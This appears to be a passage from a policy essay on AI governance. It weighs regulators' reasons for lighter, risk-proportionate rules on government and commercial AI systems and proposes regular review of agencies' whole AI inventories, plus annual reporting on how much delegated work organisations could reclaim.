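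Regulators mostly defend lighter rules by citing burden, speed or readiness. Vought wants to "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" and keep safeguards proportionate to the risk of each use. OMB considers individual reports on commercial products unworkable, Canadian officials ran short of time, and the EU wanted its standards ready first. Singapore wants guardrails that leave "space for innovation", in the words of Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

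These are fair reasons to review low-risk systems less often or to delay a complicated rule, but weaker reasons for never reviewing the list as a whole, which takes far less work than reviewing every system on it. The latest US inventory averages about 64 entries per agency. At 100 words per entry, an agency head could read a list of average length in about half an hour. NASA's much longer list would take about three and a half hours.

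Proportionality has a flaw here, because risk-based rules usually classify systems one at a time and can miss how much work an organisation has handed over in total. A regulator could keep the lighter rules for individual systems and also require each organisation to report every year how much of that work it could take back.
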